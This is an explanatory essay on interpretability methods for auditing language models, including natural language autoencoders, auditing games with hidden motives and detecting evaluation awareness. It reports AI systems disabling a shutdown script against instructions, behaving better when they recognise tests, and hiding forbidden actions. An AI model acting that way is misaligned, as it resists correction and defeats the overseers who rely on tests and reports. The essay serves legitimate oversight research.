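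The gradient methods look less impressive beside the decision-tree program in the last row of the table. With misleading explanations, the program scored within 0.2 points of RelP without using the model's internals. It had the advantage of assuming that the rule was a tree, which a real auditor wouldn't know. But its score suggests that GPT-5.1 could have got much of the same improvement by using the ten examples better.

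RelP's advantage is clearer when the auditor only has to name the right fields. Zhong and colleagues measured this with

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If a rule uses oversight, logging and risk, and the auditor names oversight, logging and tool access, precision, recall and F1 are all 2/3. For models without explanations, RelP raised the average F1 from 61.6% to 78.4%. Predicting the answers also requires the right thresholds and combinations, and a tree with four fields has 15 branching points. No method predicted more than 61% of the answers on four-field trees.

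To find out why the tools differed so much, the researchers scored each field in the car purchases using each tool's output, then calculated how much of the variation in scores came from whether the field was part of the rule. The share was 56% for RelP and 19% for ordinary gradients, but only about 2% or less for the SAE methods and the logit lens. Nearly half of the variation in the logit lens scores came from which field was being scored. The logit lens could show that the text mentioned a car's brand, but not whether the model used the brand in its decision. Heap and colleagues found a similar weakness in SAE labels.

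An AI agent, Claude Code, found only small improvements to the auditor after trying 78 versions in about 25 hours, at a cost of roughly $600 and with no human advice about methods. Its best version raised accuracy from RelP's 80.7% to 82.7% on the car-purchase models the agent was working on, and from 79.2% to 80.6% in the other two scenarios. The agent discarded more than 45 attempts, including ones that used SAE features and attention weights, and did not find a new kind of useful signal. It had a clear score and could try dozens of ideas, so a shortage of ideas to test wasn't the only obstacle on this problem.

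These numbers may not apply directly to frontier models, because Gemma-2-2B is tiny and the auditor followed a fixed procedure that did not let it choose its own experiments. An auditor that could choose the inputs would change one field at a time and see whether the answer flipped, which needs no access to the model's internals. RelP's advantage was about 10 points with three examples and shrank as examples were added, so tools of this kind may be most useful for behaviour so rare that the auditor has few examples of it.

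The results also depended on the input format. With misleading explanations, RelP's advantage was only 1.1 points in one format and 6 in another. Zhong and colleagues argue that methods that struggle in such a simple setting are unlikely to solve real audits. This is persuasive for identifying which inputs matter, but a tool that is bad at that could still be good at revealing a hidden motive.

### Whether oversight needs a mechanism

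If circuits and SAE features do so little for an audit, interpretability researchers could try to solve safety problems with whatever method works. Neel Nanda, Josh Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind took this position in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025). Fully reverse-engineering neural networks was no longer their team's main goal. The team planned to choose problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI, measure progress on a concrete task and try the simplest methods first.

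Their main example was an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0%, largely because the model had become better at recognising tests. When Lindsey's team subtracted a direction associated with being tested from the model's activity, the rate rose to about 8%. Researchers can find such a direction by comparing the model's activity on a prompt that says the model is being tested with its activity on a similar prompt that doesn't. The team didn't have to work out a circuit, and SAEs did not provide a better direction.

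In another case, the DeepMind researchers investigated a model's behaviour without looking inside it. While solving maths problems in a simulated computer environment, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown took priority. When the researchers stated that shutdown came first, the model always complied. The investigation was convincing and needed few resources, but it depended on readable reasoning, which newer models provide less reliably.

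The team's experience with SAEs was a further reason for the change. It had spent much of 2024 on them, often measuring progress by how well they reconstructed a model's activations, but results on practical tasks were mostly disappointing. For example, the researchers had expected classifiers built on a few SAE features to cope better with unfamiliar data, and they mostly did not. The team still considers SAEs good for discovering things nobody was looking for, which supports a limited version of the case for searching without a hypothesis.

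Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar change a year later. Lindsey writes that it now concentrates on work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including monitoring for misalignment that models don't put into words. One reason is that AI systems have carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to find out why. Anthropic already uses production monitors built on tools that translate internal activity into text, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

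The two teams work somewhat differently. Nanda and the other DeepMind researchers advise finding a measurable task early, or limiting open-ended exploration to a couple of weeks before checking whether it has led anywhere. According to their post, Lindsey prefers to explore an interesting behaviour freely and uses objective tasks mainly to confirm the result.

Critics worry that this approach will crowd out basic science. One commenter on the DeepMind post doubted that Newton or Darwin could have said in advance how their discoveries would be useful. The post concedes that undirected research might produce the most important insights, but argues that researchers already do too much of it because they enjoy it. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that interpretability methods take more resources than the black-box methods they compete with, so only work that outperforms those methods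 survives, even if it explains little.

This is a real drawback, but *Pando* shows why the baselines are necessary. Without baselines, researchers could have attributed the auditor's 75% accuracy to SAE features, even though the auditor would have reached it without those features. The objection is stronger when a model encounters new conditions. Subtracting a direction revealed more misaligned behaviour in one set of tests, but that success gives little reason to expect the same direction to work in the next model, whereas an explanation of how the model recognises tests might give more.

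### Turning activity into text

The most ambitious of the new tools is the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which describes a model's activity in ordinary sentences. Unlike an SAE, whose features someone has to label, an NLA rewrites an activation vector as text and uses that text to rebuild the vector. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train it as follows:

1. Make two copies of the model under study. One becomes the verbaliser, which turns a vector into text, and the other becomes the reconstructor, which turns text into a vector.
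2. Give both a start by training them on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 has written of ordinary passages.
3. Take a vector *h* from a middle or late layer of the original model and have the verbaliser write a description *z*.
4. Have the reconstructor rebuild the vector from *z* alone, and measure the squared error ‖h − AR(z)‖², where AR(z) is the rebuilt vector.
5. Reward the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to a small error, train the reconstructor to reduce the error further, and repeat with many vectors.

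The researchers report the result as

fraction of variance explained = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared error when always guessing the mean vector).

As an invented example, if guessing the mean gives an error of 1.0 and the NLA gives an error of 0.3, the fraction is 0.7. In the study, the NLAs' fractions started at about 0.3 to 0.4 after the summaries and rose to 0.6 to 0.8.

This procedure doesn't directly reward true descriptions, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code that people can't read. But paraphrasing the descriptions, changing the order of their points and translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

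An investigation of an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 is the best example of what an NLA can contribute. The model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one case, the NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian before the word "vodka", the most obvious cue, appeared in the prompt. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". The descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a native speaker of another language, so the researchers suspected faulty training data. They found examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer was still in the original language. They could check this explanation in the data without trusting the NLA.

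Researchers can also test a description by editing it. Opus 4.6 rhymed "grab it" with "rabbit", and the NLA's description of the model's activity at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, converted both versions back into vectors and added the difference to the model's activity. The rhyme then changed as intended about half the time. Some of the other results were incoherent, so the description captured something that affected the output but not a complete plan.

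### The auditing game without the training data

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then tried NLAs on the model organism with the 52 reward-model biases. Their auditing agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, chosen because it had no knowledge of the original study of the game. They trained an NLA and an SAE on general text that did not include the documents about the fictional paper. In a typical successful audit, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, read the NLA's descriptions of the model's activity and found references to known biases in reward models.

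Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents with an NLA but no access to the training data found the model's hidden motive 12% to 15% of the time. Without an NLA, they succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) revealed individual habits, such as adding chocolate, but not the motive that connected them.

This is a large relative improvement and exceeds what SAEs achieved in the earlier study, although the researchers caution that the results can't be compared directly because the studies used different agents. At least 85% of the audits still failed. The NLA also did not significantly increase the number of odd habits that the agents found. When agents could search only the first-stage training data, which contained the documents about the fictional paper, they did well without an NLA, and adding one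 did not help.

The researchers chose which layer to train the NLA on using knowledge that a real auditor might not have. Earlier research had located a feature for reward-model bias near the middle of the network, so they used that layer. NLAs trained on a later layer described specific biases but did not mention reward models. An auditor who did not know what to look for might have chosen the wrong layer, or would have had to train several NLAs.

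The grading also needs some caution. Claude Opus 4.6 marked the reports using a rubric that the researchers had extended to give credit for evidence from inside the model. The old rubric undervalued such evidence, so the change was reasonable, but it could favour NLAs. Two of the researchers adjusted the rubric until its grades matched their own on 22 reports, so the match doesn't show how well the rubric works on other reports.

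### Signs that a model has recognised a test

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used NLAs to look for signs that a model had recognised a test, which is called evaluation awareness. This matters for oversight because a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test seems safer than it is. For each transcript, they took NLA descriptions of the model's activity at 50 random points in its responses. They counted the transcript as showing evaluation awareness if another language model found signs of it in any of the 50 descriptions.

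This happened in 16% of transcripts on a test of destructive actions during programming, although Opus 4.6 never wrote that it might be in a test. The figure was 26% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and below 1% in ordinary conversations with Claude.

A transcript is counted if the judge flags even one of its descriptions, so the measure is sensitive to errors. If the judge wrongly flagged one description in a thousand, it would wrongly flag about 5% of transcripts with 50 descriptions each (1 − 0.999⁵⁰). The low rate in ordinary conversations suggests that the judge made fewer errors than this, but benchmark questions probably cause more false positives, because a description may mention an exam-like format without implying that the model has recognised a test.

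The researchers therefore also steered Opus 4.6 toward or away from evaluation awareness, and the NLA measure moved in the expected direction. Rewriting test prompts to sound more realistic lowered the measure or left it unchanged in all 11 evaluations. These results support using NLAs to compare tests, but a rate of 16% doesn't mean that the model recognised exactly 16% of the tests. The measure can also miss obvious cases. On a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, it detected less awareness than the model expressed in writing, because the 50 random points it used often missed the relevant passage.

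### False details and high costs

NLA descriptions often contain made-up details. One quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the text. Another named a particular Korean king, but the passage was only about historical records from that king's dynasty. The general subject is usually right even when the details are wrong, and claims that recur at several neighbouring points in the text are more likely to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also deleted claims one at a time. Deleting true claims worsened the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to identify which claims were false.

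Readers can check a claim about a jacket against the original text, but not a claim that the model was trying to mislead a grader. The verbaliser could have inferred the second claim instead of reading it from the model's activity. The rate of false claims about the text stayed roughly the same throughout training, so more training of the same kind may not solve the problem.

Using an NLA on everything a model writes would also take too much computation. The verbaliser produces about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing one activation for every token in a 10,000-token transcript would produce about five million tokens. Training an NLA for Gemma-3-27B, an open model that is small by frontier standards, took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors, not counting the initial training on summaries. For now, NLAs are better suited to investigating suspicious passages closely than to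 continuous monitoring.

### The case for stating a hypothesis first

An NLA's description doesn't come with a test that could prove it wrong. *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* (Barez, 2026) proposes a system in which AI agents generate explicit hypotheses about a model and test them. The paper is a research agenda from the University of Oxford and has no results yet.

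Barez's main example is a doctor whose AI system recommends against surgery for a 72-year-old patient. One of the model's components is active for this patient, and it might respond to age or to medical risk in general. If it responds to risk, removing it to correct an age bias would also stop the model from accounting for legitimate risks.

The agent writes two new cases to tell the explanations apart. A young patient with many risk factors should activate a risk component but not an age component, and an elderly patient with few risk factors should do the reverse. The agent then drops the explanation that fails, refines the other one and keeps testing until it can predict the component's behaviour on varied inputs. It describes the result in medical terms and, if the doctor asks, changes the model permanently.

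Barez wants to judge explanations by whether they help experts notice the model's mistakes. This is a better standard than whether experts like an explanation, since the Diplomacy specialists gave high ratings to hypotheses that mostly failed a prediction test. Barez also proposes counting how often an explanation leads experts to reject a correct answer. Otherwise, an explanation that made doctors distrust every answer would score well, because they would catch every error.

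The agenda also treats a successful correction as evidence that the agent found the right component. This is less convincing, because a correction can work for the wrong reason, as Makelov and colleagues found with patching.

The proposed check on repairs has a similar problem. Suppose a doctor asks the system to stop considering hair colour. A second AI, the investigator model, answers questions about the first model's activity, and the system changes the first model's weights until the investigator answers that hair colour has no influence. The system then confirms the repair by querying the investigator again on test cases. But the repair may only have hidden the signal that the investigator relies on. It would be safer to change the hair colour in a patient's record and see whether the recommendation changes.

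In practice, Barez disagrees with users of NLAs less than it first appears. He describes learned translators of activity as useful parts of the system, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using NLAs to generate hypotheses and other methods to confirm them. They took this approach to investigate why Opus 4.6 reported 491, the correct answer to a sum, when the calculation tool had returned 492. The NLA's output suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand, and an attribution graph supported this.

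### Trusting one AI to report on another

All these methods rely on one AI system to report on another, and the reporter may simply not be good enough. A negative report from a weak auditor says very little. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden motive, and an auditor finds such motives 15% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If it finds nothing, the chance falls only to

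(0.10 × 0.85) / (0.10 × 0.85 + 0.90) = 8.6%.

With an auditor that finds 90% of hidden motives, it would fall to 1.1%.

Repeating the audit would help if the attempts were independent. Twenty audits, each with a 15% chance of success, would have a 96% chance of finding the motive at least once. But only about three of the 20 reports would be right, and someone would have to recognise them. Repeated audits by the same model may also fail in the same way, just as AI judges make correlated errors.

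An NLA's verbaliser starts as a copy of the model it describes, which probably helps it read that model's activity. But if the model can't put some of its information into words, the copy may be unable to either. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, which mechanistic methods might detect even if the model can't describe it.

The interpreter might also be dishonest. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that a verbaliser may report honestly even when the original model would not, because the verbaliser is rewarded for describing the model's activity well enough to rebuild it. This is plausible, but they did not test it on a model that was trying to deceive its interpreter. The verbaliser also gives many false details, so this reward doesn't guarantee accuracy.

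Barez suggests training the investigator on cases with known answers and trusting it only on the kinds of property it has learned to detect. This gives auditors some basis for trust, but they most want to find the problems that nobody thought to include in the training cases. *Prospects for Alignment Automation* expects automated interpretability in general to progress well where a program can verify the results, but similarly warns that the methods may help only with safety problems that have well-specified objectives.

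People can avoid relying on an AI agent's honesty by asking it for evidence they can check themselves, such as a prompt that produces the bad behaviour, a document in the training data or an intervention with a result predicted in advance. A person can check a few such items even if the agent has read a million transcripts to find them. People can also measure how often agents miss known problems by including model organisms (models deliberately trained to have such problems) among the models under audit, without telling the agents which ones they are.

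Outsiders could do some of this checking. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to bring in evaluators from several independent organisations to verify safety practices and report incidents, with access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. Their independence would help with problems that the company has a reason to overlook, but they would be just as short of reading time.

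People can still find common problems by reading a random sample of transcripts. If a person reads 300 and finds nothing wrong, they can be 95% confident that a reader would notice a problem in fewer than 1% of all transcripts. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, people would have to read about 30,000 transcripts, which would take 2,500 hours at five minutes each. For rarer problems, they will usually have to let an AI system choose what they read, and check its choices by hiding known examples among the transcripts.
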